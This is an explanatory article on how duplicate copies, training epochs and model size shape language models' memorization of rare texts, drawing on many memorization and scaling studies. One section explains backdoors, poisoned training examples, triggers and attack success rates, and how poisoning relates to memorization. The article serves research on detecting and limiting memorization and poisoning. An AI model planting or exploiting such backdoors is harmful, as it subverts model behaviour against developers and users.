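# How data repetition and epoch count shape the memorization of rare behaviours and backdoors

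## What does it mean for a model to memorize a rare example?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a huge collection of existing writing. Most of that writing is used once or a few times in training and has only a slight, general effect on the model. But a model can also retain information about particular training examples, which researchers call memorization. It may then be able to recite a paragraph of a novel, give out a private person's email address, or behave oddly whenever a certain phrase appears, because somebody planted that behaviour in a few training documents.

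Whether memorization is desirable depends on the example. Privacy and copyright are reasons to limit it, but developers also train models on small numbers of safety demonstrations that they want the models to retain. How well a model retains a rare example depends partly on how often training repeats it, and "how often" can mean more than one thing.

### How training works

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. The training loss is the penalty for giving too little probability to the token that actually came next: the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.99 costs 0.01. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.)

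Training lowers the loss in small updates called gradient steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of text, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, and shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. A document that appears once in training contributes to only one of these shifts, and later steps on other documents move the same parameters again. The model keeps what remains of that shift, not a copy of the document.

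A single document is a tiny share of a model's training data. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters, was first pretrained on 4 trillion tokens of general text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the shorter "mid-training" stage that follows, which covers another 50 billion tokens in 23,852 gradient steps of about 2 million tokens each. A one-page text of 400 tokens makes up roughly one five-thousandth of a single step. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant in several stages. OLMo 2 is trained on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

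### Copies, epochs and different texts

A model can see the same content more than once during training in three ways. First, the corpus may contain several copies of a text, as the web does with licence agreements and famous speeches. An exact copy is a duplicate, and a copy with small changes is a near-duplicate. Second, developers may train on the entire dataset more than once, and each full pass is an epoch. Third, different texts may teach the same thing. For example, fifty newspaper reports of one election contain the same facts but have almost no sentences in common.

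An exposure is one occasion on which a model trains on a given example. Two quantities then describe how common the example is:

exposure count = copies in the corpus × epochs

rate = copies in the corpus ÷ number of examples in the corpus

Suppose that a corpus of one billion documents contains 10 copies of some text, and that training runs for 4 epochs. The exposure count is 10 × 4 = 40. The rate is one in 100 million, regardless of the number of epochs, because each epoch repeats the whole corpus. If another billion documents are added, none of which contains the text, the rate halves to one in 200 million, but the text still gets 40 exposures. The average spacing between exposures doubles from 100 million documents to 200 million. Some studies calculate the rate in tokens instead of examples.

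"Rare" can mean a low count or a low rate, and an experiment can vary one while holding the other fixed. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same texts, with up to 256 copies of each, into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and into one of 500 billion. The exposure counts were the same in both, but the inserted text made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016% in the larger. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) came closer to fixing the rate and varying the count. They kept invented documents at about 5% of every batch, regardless of the size of the document set, so a small set went through more epochs than a large one in the same number of steps.

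Near-duplicates make it harder to count how often a model has seen an example. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted 100-token sequences in training data together with altered copies, and calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same level of memorization. An altered copy with 10 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and one with 50 replaced was equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19. Most of this effect came from the tokens that the copies shared, since replacements that preserved the meaning helped only marginally more than replacements that did not.

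Near-copies are common in natural data. Even in SlimPajama, a pretraining corpus with duplicate documents removed, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 within about ten edits. Counting only exact copies therefore usually underestimates repetition in natural data. In cleaner experiments, researchers insert their own text after removing anything that matches it, as Wei and colleagues did when they discarded 7,540 documents.

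### How researchers detect memorization

Nobody can open a model and read off which documents it retains. Researchers have to test for it from outside.

The simplest test compares the loss on a training text with the loss on similar text that the model never trained on. The texts must be similar because some writing is easy to predict even if the model hasn't seen it. Banaei and colleagues made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which of each pair went into training. The control was the Allen Institute's run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. Among the 4,832 pairs of new documents in which one document was inserted once, that single exposure lowered its loss by 0.0221 nats per token relative to its partner, or about 2% more probability for each token. The effect was small but consistent, favoring the inserted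 document in 85.4% of pairs.

The same experiment shows how a careless comparison could mislead. ArXiv papers that neither run had trained on also gained 0.0421 nats per token, apparently because the altered run had trained on so many other arXiv papers. Including a paper in the training data accounted for a gain of only 0.0232 nats per token on that paper.

When there is a right answer, a tester can check whether it has the lowest loss among several candidates. Wei and colleagues, for instance, inserted one of two paraphrases of a headline and checked whether the model had a lower loss on the inserted one. Word-for-word extraction is a more demanding test. The tester gives the model the beginning of a training text, often 50 tokens, and checks whether the model continues it exactly, often for another 50. A model that can do this has memorized the text verbatim.

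Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training set. The test, called an attack even when an auditor runs it, computes a score, typically from the model's loss on the text, and guesses "yes" if the score is above some threshold. Researchers often summarize an attack's performance as an AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

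Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized. Every one of these methods can miss text that the model has memorized. The loss, for example, depends on the form of the text used in the test. When Banaei and colleagues trained on papers converted from their LaTeX source files and then measured the loss on text taken from the PDFs of the same papers, they found only about a third of the effect.

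A multiple-choice test can detect memorization when the question is asked in one direction and miss it in the other. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under randomly assigned usernames. Given a username and ten persona descriptions, their models picked the right persona barely more often than chance. Given the persona and ten usernames, the best model picked the right username up to 34% of the time.

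A test can fail to extract a memorized passage because it makes too few attempts. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) computed the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, would correctly continue each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. They set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability for any passage of original prose in a later book by the same author, which was too recent for the model to have trained on. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. Passages near the threshold had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so extracting one at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

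When membership inference fails, the cause may be a weak attack rather than a lack of memorization. On the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted once, the best attack that used only the finished model reached an AUC of 0.566, while an attack that could also consult the control run reached 0.767. Even this stronger attack identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others, though 13 matched pairs together were usually enough to show that training had used a collection. This fits with earlier advice that *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats, which is to use membership inference to audit data in aggregate and not as proof about one text.

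The methods do not simply rank texts in the same order, either. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found no correlation between the success of membership inference and the success of extraction. (The tests also begin to register at different numbers of copies.)

A test can also count a passage as memorized when the model only predicted it, so its result is not a strict lower bound. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and asked for the next 10 tokens. It reproduced 7.54% of the passages from its training data, but also 1.84% of passages written after its training ended, which it could only have predicted. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so long matches are much more reliable evidence of memorization than short ones.

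A model's exact completion of a text doesn't prove that it memorized the text. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a list of medical abbreviations that occurred once in the training data of Pythia 6.9B, and that the model completed exactly. A version of the model saved before that exposure also completed the list. Claims of memorization therefore depend on what the model would have done without the text, and a test gives a lower bound on memorization only after subtracting the completions the model would have produced anyway.

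### Strings, behaviours and backdoors

All these tests concern particular texts, but for many rare examples it matters more whether the model learns something from them that it can use elsewhere.

A model can learn to recite a text without learning to use the information in it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on invented events, some described in terse lists of facts and some in varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. Training loss fell almost to zero on the lists, but the lists helped the models least in answering multiple-choice questions about the events. The set of lists was also much smaller and went through more epochs, so format may not be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues inserted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a reasoning test, into the training data. As the number of copies rose, accuracy fell on the same questions written as fill-in-the-blank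 sentences. At high copy counts, their larger model could supply a person's details from the name alone more accurately after training on paraphrased biographies than after training on exact copies.

A model can reproduce a memorized string even when the prompt differs slightly from the training text. When Stanford AI Lab researchers changed the surname and the house number in the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, the model still produced the original continuation.

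A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a topic. An attacker can create one by adding poisoned examples, which are training examples planted to change a model's behaviour, to an otherwise clean corpus. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If a tester adds the trigger to 200 new questions and the behaviour appears on 150 of them, the rate is 75%. That rate means little unless the tester also measures how often the behaviour appears on the same questions without the trigger. Studies also use different criteria for deciding whether the behaviour appeared, so their rates may not be comparable.

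A backdoor is like a memorized string in that a cue triggers it and ordinary use may not reveal it. Both can come from a tiny part of the training data. Wei and colleagues suggest that methods that reduce memorization may also reduce poisoning, since both depend on how models learn specific examples. This is a conjecture, because their experiments planted no backdoors.

A memorized string has one correct continuation, whereas a backdoor has to work on inputs that appeared in no training example. Its output may also be a kind of response with no fixed text, such as a refusal in any wording. A model could therefore in principle recite every poisoned example without having a working backdoor, or have a working backdoor without being able to recite any of them. Testers have to try the trigger on new inputs, because neither the loss nor extraction can show whether the backdoor works.

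Exposures are also counted differently for an association than for a document. If a model is trained for one epoch on 100 poisoned documents that share a trigger but otherwise have different texts, each document has an exposure count of 1, while the association between trigger and behaviour appears 100 times. Ten such documents over ten epochs would also give 100 appearances, but with a tenth as many distinct texts. Whether the two training sets produce equally strong backdoors has to be tested by experiment, since it can't be worked out from exposure counts.

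## How many copies does memorization take, and how does model size change that?

A language model usually has to train on a text many times before it can recite it, and a larger model needs fewer copies than a smaller one. The number of copies needed also depends on the text and on how the tester prompts the model. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) gives a rough idea of the scale. It sampled passages that Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, could recite. About 94% of them occurred in at least one in 5 million training examples, or about 20 copies in the whole corpus.

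### Copies, model size and the length of the prompt

The standard measurements come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, code and other text. A random sample of the Pile would contain almost no heavily repeated passages, so the researchers grouped passages by their number of exact copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 passages of each length from every group. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as extractable if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly when choosing its most likely token at each step.

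The share of extractable passages rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000. The share rose in the same way with model size, and ten times as many parameters added 19 percentage points, or about 6 per doubling.

Prompt length mattered just as much. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens of each, and 65% when prompted with 450. A claim that a text needs 100 copies to be memorized therefore means little without a prompt length.

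These percentages describe a sample full of repeated text, not the Pile as a whole. When Carlini and colleagues drew passages from the Pile at random and gave the models 950 tokens of each, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest, with 1/48 as many parameters, completed 4%. The difference is small because most passages in the Pile appear too few times for any of these models to recite them.

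Larger models also predict unseen text better, which could make them appear to have memorized more. To check this, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of similarly sized models trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages in the repeated-text sample, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did not do noticeably better than smaller ones. Most of what GPT-Neo recited was therefore memorized.

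Larger models also memorized more in the other model families that Carlini and colleagues tested, but the effect of copies was less consistent. T5 models learn by filling in words deleted from a text. They memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies *more* often than passages with 159 to 196, and the difference was too large to be chance. Many passages in the lower band were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. The OPT models trained on a deduplicated corpus that only partly overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo did. Differences in training data therefore outweighed a 500-fold difference in size, but the team couldn't tell whether deduplication or the different mix of text was responsible.

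### Copying without a prompt

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured how much training text models copy when they receive no prompt. They found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus whose makers had already removed some duplicates. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and two more on versions of C4 with further duplicates removed, then generated 100,000 samples from each. In the first model's output, between 1.6% and 1.9% of tokens belonged to a stretch of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, compared with between 0.1% and 0.3% for the other two.

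This comparison shows that duplicates cause most unprompted copying, but not how copying increases with the number of duplicates. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted the copies of every 100-character string in the training data of several models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They then estimated how often each string would appear if a model generated as much text as it had trained on. On average, a string with 10 copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one, whereas it would appear only 10 times as often if models reproduced the frequencies in their data.

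Suppose that the frequency in the output grows as a power of the number of copies, *d*:

expected appearances ∝ *d*ᵏ

Since 10ᵏ = 1,000, *k* is about 3, and doubling the copies multiplies the expected appearances by about eight. This is an average over 1 to 10 copies, not a law that Kandpal and colleagues propose. The models still fell well short of perfect memorization. A string with *d* copies appeared far fewer than *d* times in the simulated output, and strings with a single copy hardly ever appeared. Training for more epochs raised all of these frequencies. For the smallest model, doubling the epochs roughly tripled the expected appearances at every copy count.

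Carlini and colleagues found that each additional copy of a passage added less to memorization, while Kandpal and colleagues found that each added more, but the two studies measured memorization differently. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of passages that a model could finish from a long prompt, which can't exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model would both start and finish a particular string.

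The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small gains on each token compound. If a model gives every token in a 25-token string a probability of 0.8, it produces the string with probability 0.8²⁵, or 0.4%. Raising each token's probability to 0.95 makes the string's probability 28%, about 73 times as high. Compounding may explain part of the steep rise, although Kandpal and colleagues did not determine the cause.

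They found that standard membership inference was close to guessing for strings with one copy but reached an AUC of up to 0.90 for heavily repeated ones. Newer work by Banaei and colleagues corrects the conclusion about single copies. Their method, which uses a control run, did much better than guessing on documents inserted once. A single exposure therefore leaves a trace, though one far too weak for the model to recite the document.

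### Can a model recite a text it has seen once?

Researchers regularly find passages that a model can reproduce verbatim even though they seem to occur only once in its training data. Huang and colleagues took the 6% of reproduced passages in their sample that had appeared rare and sorted them by hand.

- **Templates** made up 54%. In computer code, for instance, the prompt may contain a function's name and the continuation may only repeat it in a standard form.
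- **Variations** made up 21%. These were common texts, such as a Bible passage, in a version with unusual spacing, punctuation or wording. A search for exact matches had missed the other copies.
- **Patterns** made up 17%, including lists of consecutive numbers.
- **Combinations** of common phrases, such as lists of medical abbreviations, made up the other 8%.

So the passages either had uncounted copies or were predictable without any copy. A passage memorized from one exposure would be hard to find by searching, so the team also tested single exposures directly. They collected passages from web pages published after the Pile's cut-off date and checked that none overlapped with the Pile by more than 50 characters. They then resumed training two half-finished Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and placed one new passage in the first batch. Over the next 200 steps, they repeatedly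 measured the longest stretch of it that the model could recite.

With batches of 128 examples, the larger model's best result was an average of 12 tokens, between 25 and 100 steps after the exposure. When the team shuffled a passage's tokens into random order, the result was about 5 tokens.

The experiment's conditions favoured memorization more than ordinary pretraining does. A step covered 128 × 224 = 28,672 tokens, compared with 1,024 × 2,048, or about 2.1 million, in Pythia's original training, so the new passage made up a share of its step about 73 times larger. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, was also about twice as high as at that point in the original run. Huang and colleagues conclude that models of up to 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure in pretraining. Their experiment can't rule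 out such memorization in today's much larger models.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They studied passages that were hard to compress and that Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, another open model, had seen once. The models did not memorize most of these passages, but they could reproduce some with few errors, even long after the exposure.

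The dispute depends on how "once" is defined. Duan and colleagues treated a training example as a repeat only if it shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with the passage. Two of the passages they print are an automatic chat-room message directing Spanish speakers to another channel and a blog's disclaimer about product claims. Both read like boilerplate, which exists in many slightly different versions. The compression test would not have detected such variants, because it detects only repetition within a passage. Both passages could easily be among the variations that Huang and colleagues describe.

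*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses a problem with how researchers commonly decide whether a text was in the training data. They look for long enough runs of matching words or tokens, but a model can complete a text word for word even when this test finds no copy.

Better evidence comes from a carefully deduplicated training set. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 64-token passages of web text after an additional round of deduplication. Models with very small training sets could complete all their training passages. As the training set grew, the share they could complete fell until it nearly equalled the share of *unseen* passages that the same models could complete. By then, the models' general ability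 to predict text accounted for all the successful completions.

### What counts as a copy?

Uncounted near-duplicates also distort the copy counts in studies of repeated text. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye searched the Pile for near-duplicates of the repeated passages that researchers had used to measure memorization. Almost 30% of these passages had at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer tokens changed, and a tenth had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. A passage recorded as having 10 copies may therefore have had another 10 that differed by a few tokens, so the curves of Carlini and colleagues probably understate the repetition behind each result. Randomly assigning the number of copies, as Wei and colleagues did for their Hubble models, avoids the problem.

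The same study confirmed that near-duplicates strengthen memorization. Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.59 with one copy of an invented passage and 0.90 with 10 exact copies. When nine of the 10 copies had four tokens replaced, the AUC was still 0.87.

Models also memorize a passage from copies that are interrupted by other text. In their 2026 experiments, Shilov and colleagues cut a 100-token passage into blocks of 20 and put a random token between the blocks. Each altered copy had the same effect on memorization as 0.83 exact copies. With 10 random tokens in each gap, the figure was still 0.70. It was only 0.48 when the blocks were scattered separately through the training data, so the models were learning how the blocks fitted together despite the interruptions. None of the altered copies shares 30 consecutive tokens with the original, so Duan and colleagues' criterion would not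 have counted any of them as repeats.

Near-duplicates also help explain why deduplicated models still memorize. Carlini and colleagues tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the model trained without exact duplicates had memorized 1.2%, and the model trained on everything had memorized 3.6%. But the deduplicated model still memorized passages with more than about 400 original copies unusually often. They suspect that passages with so many copies also have variants that the deduplication missed.

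It is less clear whether two texts with the same *meaning* count as copies. Shared meaning added little in the 2026 experiments, but *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such texts, including translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

Both findings could be right. Shilov and colleagues measured how well models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters memorized a particular string. Kazdan and colleagues considered whether a second text gives the model a redundant training signal, and a translation can do so without helping the model recite the original. If Kazdan and colleagues' result also holds for behaviours, differently worded examples of one behaviour would act more like repetition in a large model than in a small one, which would be a reason to be cautious about applying copy counts from small models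 to large ones.

The number of copies a model needs also depends on the text. Duan and colleagues found that models need fewer repeats to memorize passages that compress well because of their internal patterns. A list of serial numbers may need hardly any repeats, while a random password of the same length needs many. This makes it harder to judge privacy risk from average figures, which include a lot of text that is easy to memorize but irrelevant to privacy.

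### Why do larger models need fewer copies?

Huang and colleagues found that the passages larger models recited had typically occurred fewer times in the training data. For Pythia 160M, the median recited passage occurred in 4 of every 100,000 training examples, or about 3,900 times in the corpus. The median fell to about 980 times for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and about 880 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so most of the drop came between the 160M and 2.8B models. These medians are not the minimum number of copies needed for memorization.

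In controlled insertion experiments, the larger model also needed fewer exposures to memorize new text. After 20 exposures to a new passage, the 2.8-billion-parameter model could recite longer stretches than the 160-million-parameter model could after 40.

Better prediction is part of the explanation. A model that gives the next token a probability of one half needs one more bit of information to be certain of it, and a model that gives it a probability of one eighth needs three. A model that predicts ordinary English well therefore has less left to learn about any particular English passage. Huang and colleagues found that a control model that had never seen the inserted passages could predict about a quarter of the tokens the trained model recited. They also compared early and late versions of the same model, which differ in quality but not size, and found that the later versions memorized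 longer stretches.

But prediction can't be the whole explanation, because later versions also memorized longer stretches of shuffled text, which has almost no structure to predict. Huang and colleagues suggest that models learn general ways of storing arbitrary strings from training on things like web addresses and the digits of π.

Larger models also memorized their training data faster, and memorized more of it, according to Xiong and colleagues' summary of *Memorization Without Overfitting*, a 2022 paper by Kushal Tirumala and colleagues. Overfitting, where a model improves on its training data while getting worse on new data, did not fully explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues still list the cause as an open question.

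### How much can a model store?

A larger model also has more room. Morris and colleagues measured how much by training models on random text, which offers nothing to learn except the text itself. They built passages of 64 tokens and drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying one choice out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so each passage contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the team used the model's loss to calculate how many bits it would take to write down the dataset with the model's help. The saving was the amount memorized:

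memorized bits = bits in the dataset − bits still needed with the model

Models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter across models of different sizes. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 random passages. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization.

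The estimate is higher than the roughly 2 bits per parameter that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*. The two teams used different methods, and Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge of facts.

Models need a great deal of repetition to reach their memorization ceiling. Each training run processed 2,048 passages per step for a million steps, so the model saw each passage about 500 times in a dataset of 4 million passages and about 250 times in a dataset of 8 million. By the end of training, one model had memorized only about 82% as many bits from the 4-million-passage dataset as it had from smaller datasets, and only about 55% as many from the 8-million-passage dataset. Morris and colleagues expected both figures to rise with more epochs.

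An example shows what the ceiling means at a realistic size. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which are the figures for the smallest of Meta's original Llama 3 models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Spread evenly over the training data, this comes to 0.0019 bits per token, or less than one bit for a 400-token page. Now suppose that, after everything the model knows about language in general, each token of a page still carries 3 bits of surprise. Memorizing the page word for word takes 400 × 3 = 1,200 bits. The model could hold at most 24 million such pages, which is 0.064% of what it trained on. With 2 bits per parameter, the maximum would be about 13 million pages. The real number must be lower still, because the same parameters have to store grammar, facts and skills. (The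 calculation also assumes that a ceiling measured on models with at most 20 million parameters holds for one 400 times larger.)

The model couldn't memorize all of even a much smaller training set. A common rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 160 billion tokens for this model. If its capacity were divided evenly across that text, each page would get 72 of the 1,200 bits it needs.

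But the model has plenty of room for any particular page. One page would take up a 24-millionth of its total capacity, and a thousand pages planted by an attacker or written by a safety team would take up about 0.004%. When the model fails to memorize a rare example, it usually hasn't trained on it enough.

The balance between capacity and data also affects detection. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how well a simple membership test, based only on the loss, works on an average training example. When they checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it was accurate at the extremes but less so in between, where one test scored 0.66 instead of the predicted 0.75 (0.5 is no better than guessing). The formula predicts a score of 0.5 for a model with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, and the model in the example has 1,875. The formula covers only average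 examples and a simple test, so it doesn't contradict the better results of Banaei and colleagues, who used a control run.

### Is memorizing rare examples necessary for accuracy?

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argues that a good learner has to memorize some examples it has seen only once. His argument concerns classifiers and data with a "long tail", meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together common.

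Suppose a program learns to identify plants from 100,000 labelled photographs, and 20,000 rare species each account for an average of one photograph in 100,000, so together they make up 20% of all photographs. By chance, about 37% of the rare species, or roughly 7,400, will appear in the training set exactly once. Those species will also make up about 7.4% of the photographs that people later ask the program to identify. If one of them looks unlike any other species, the program can learn its name only from that single training photograph.

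A program that ignored one-off examples would get most of that 7.4% wrong. Some one-off examples are useless because they are mislabelled or because nothing like them will come up again. But the program cannot distinguish these from the useful ones, so the most accurate strategy is to fit them all, even though fitting the useless ones doesn't help.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge evidence for this from image classifiers, but doubt that it carries over to word-for-word memory in language models. The texts that language models reproduce are mostly common and clean, such as licences, scripture and boilerplate. The results of Lee and colleagues support the doubt. Their models trained on deduplicated data copied about a tenth as much text as the original model and predicted new text as well or better, so the extra copying did not improve the original model's general accuracy.

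Feldman's argument applies better to the facts in a rare text than to its exact wording. If one document is the only source for a fact that users will later ask about, a model must retain that fact to answer correctly, but it doesn't need to retain the sentence. A phone number is an awkward case because the fact and the string are the same, and the argument gives no reason to treat a private number differently from a useful one.

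The argument also concerns what an accurate learner *should* retain, not what training achieves. The plant program can train on its photographs repeatedly until it gets every label right. A language model in pretraining may train on a document just once, which changes its predictions only slightly. Developers who want a model to retain something rare may therefore have to repeat it on purpose.

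## What does training for more epochs do?

Each extra epoch shows the model every text in the corpus again, including the rare ones. Developers repeat data because good text is scarce, and they seldom consider particular texts when choosing the number of epochs. They judge the result by the held-out loss, the loss on text kept out of training. But the held-out loss does not measure memorization, which Kandpal and colleagues found to grow with the number of epochs.

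Developers can also repeat just part of a corpus, either on purpose, by training several times on a high-quality source such as Wikipedia, or by accident, when deduplication misses copies. Repeating a small part many times can harm a model much more than repeating everything a few times.

### How many epochs are useful?

The commonly cited limit of four epochs comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The team trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, repeating the whole corpus each time. They compared models of the same size, trained on the same total number of tokens, that differed only in how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

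The team also fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated corpus is worth:

effective tokens = *U* × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))]

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of epochs after the first. Four epochs (*R* = 3) are worth 3.7*U*, almost as much as one epoch on 4*U* unique tokens. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.5*U*, and no number of epochs can be worth more than 16*U*. Repetition therefore still helps after four epochs, but beyond roughly that point repeated text is noticeably worse than new text.

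In this formula extra epochs can become useless but never harmful, whereas in practice the held-out loss eventually rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, modelled the harm directly. They counted repeated tokens as if they were new and then added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, for a model with *N* parameters, it is

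penalty = *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

where *P* is a constant that depends on the training method. Doubling the model's size or halving the unique text doubles the penalty. The team fitted the formula to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and 16 epochs of training, and it also described the 2023 runs better than the original formula did.

When the text is fixed and extra computing power is available, Muennighoff and colleagues favoured smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond some point a larger model trained for fewer epochs does better. Lovelace's team traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team had borrowed from another study. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the Muennighoff team's own single-epoch runs, and the two analyses agree once the constants are refitted. In a test with 500 million unique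 tokens and equal computing power, the older formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, and the newer one gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. The larger model predicted held-out text better.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much new text would have lowered the loss as much as the repeated text did, rather than relying on a formula. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter (counting repeats), and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. A small model with a long training run can therefore use more epochs than the old limit suggests.

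The effect of model size on the best number of epochs depends on whether the corpus grows too. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion unique tokens, held-out loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about four for one with 2 billion. When they increased the web text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs stayed near four at every size. So on a fixed corpus, held-out loss starts to rise after fewer epochs in larger models. Larger models also need fewer exposures to memorize a text.

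The limit also depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues cut their penalty by about 70% with strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, studied how many epochs keep lowering the held-out loss when computing power is not a constraint. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion unique tokens, the number was 8 with a conventional setup, 20 with a better batch size, and 32 with further changes that included joining documents into different sequences in each epoch. For a model with 153 million parameters, the numbers were 40, 112 and 240. Min measured general prediction, not memorization, but a model trained for 240 epochs is trained 240 times on a text that appears only once in the data.

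### Does the spacing of repeats matter?

Two training runs can repeat a text the same number of times but space the repetitions differently. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with a schedule that repeated each section of the corpus several times in a row before moving on. The consecutive schedule raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, whereas shuffling the sections within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01. The consecutive schedule also nearly removed the difference in loss between new text and training text. Repetitions close together may therefore leave less lasting memory of a text than the same number spread over the run, although the experiment did not test whether the models could recite the text.

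In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose timing repeats by how fast the model forgets. They first trained a 100-million-parameter model on web text without repetition and measured its loss on passages from earlier in training. Its advantage on those passages was greatest about 150 million tokens after the model saw them and mostly faded between 1 and 5 billion tokens. The pattern was the same early and late in the run.

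Zuo and colleagues then trained a model of the same size on 800 million tokens of mathematics, mixed with varying amounts of web text to change the interval between repeats of each mathematics example. With an interval of 850 million tokens, the model's score on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 epochs. It peaked after about 125 epochs with an interval of 950 million tokens, and after about 175 with 1.6 billion. They conclude that well-spaced repetition can remain useful far beyond four epochs.

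This evidence is preliminary, and spacing may not be the main cause. The second interval was only 12% longer than the first, yet the peak came four times later. The share of web text also rose from 6% to 16% between the two, and the team acknowledges that this confounds the comparison. They found that even 6% web text helped dramatically compared with mathematics alone. They tested only one subject and one small model.

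### Repeating a small part many times

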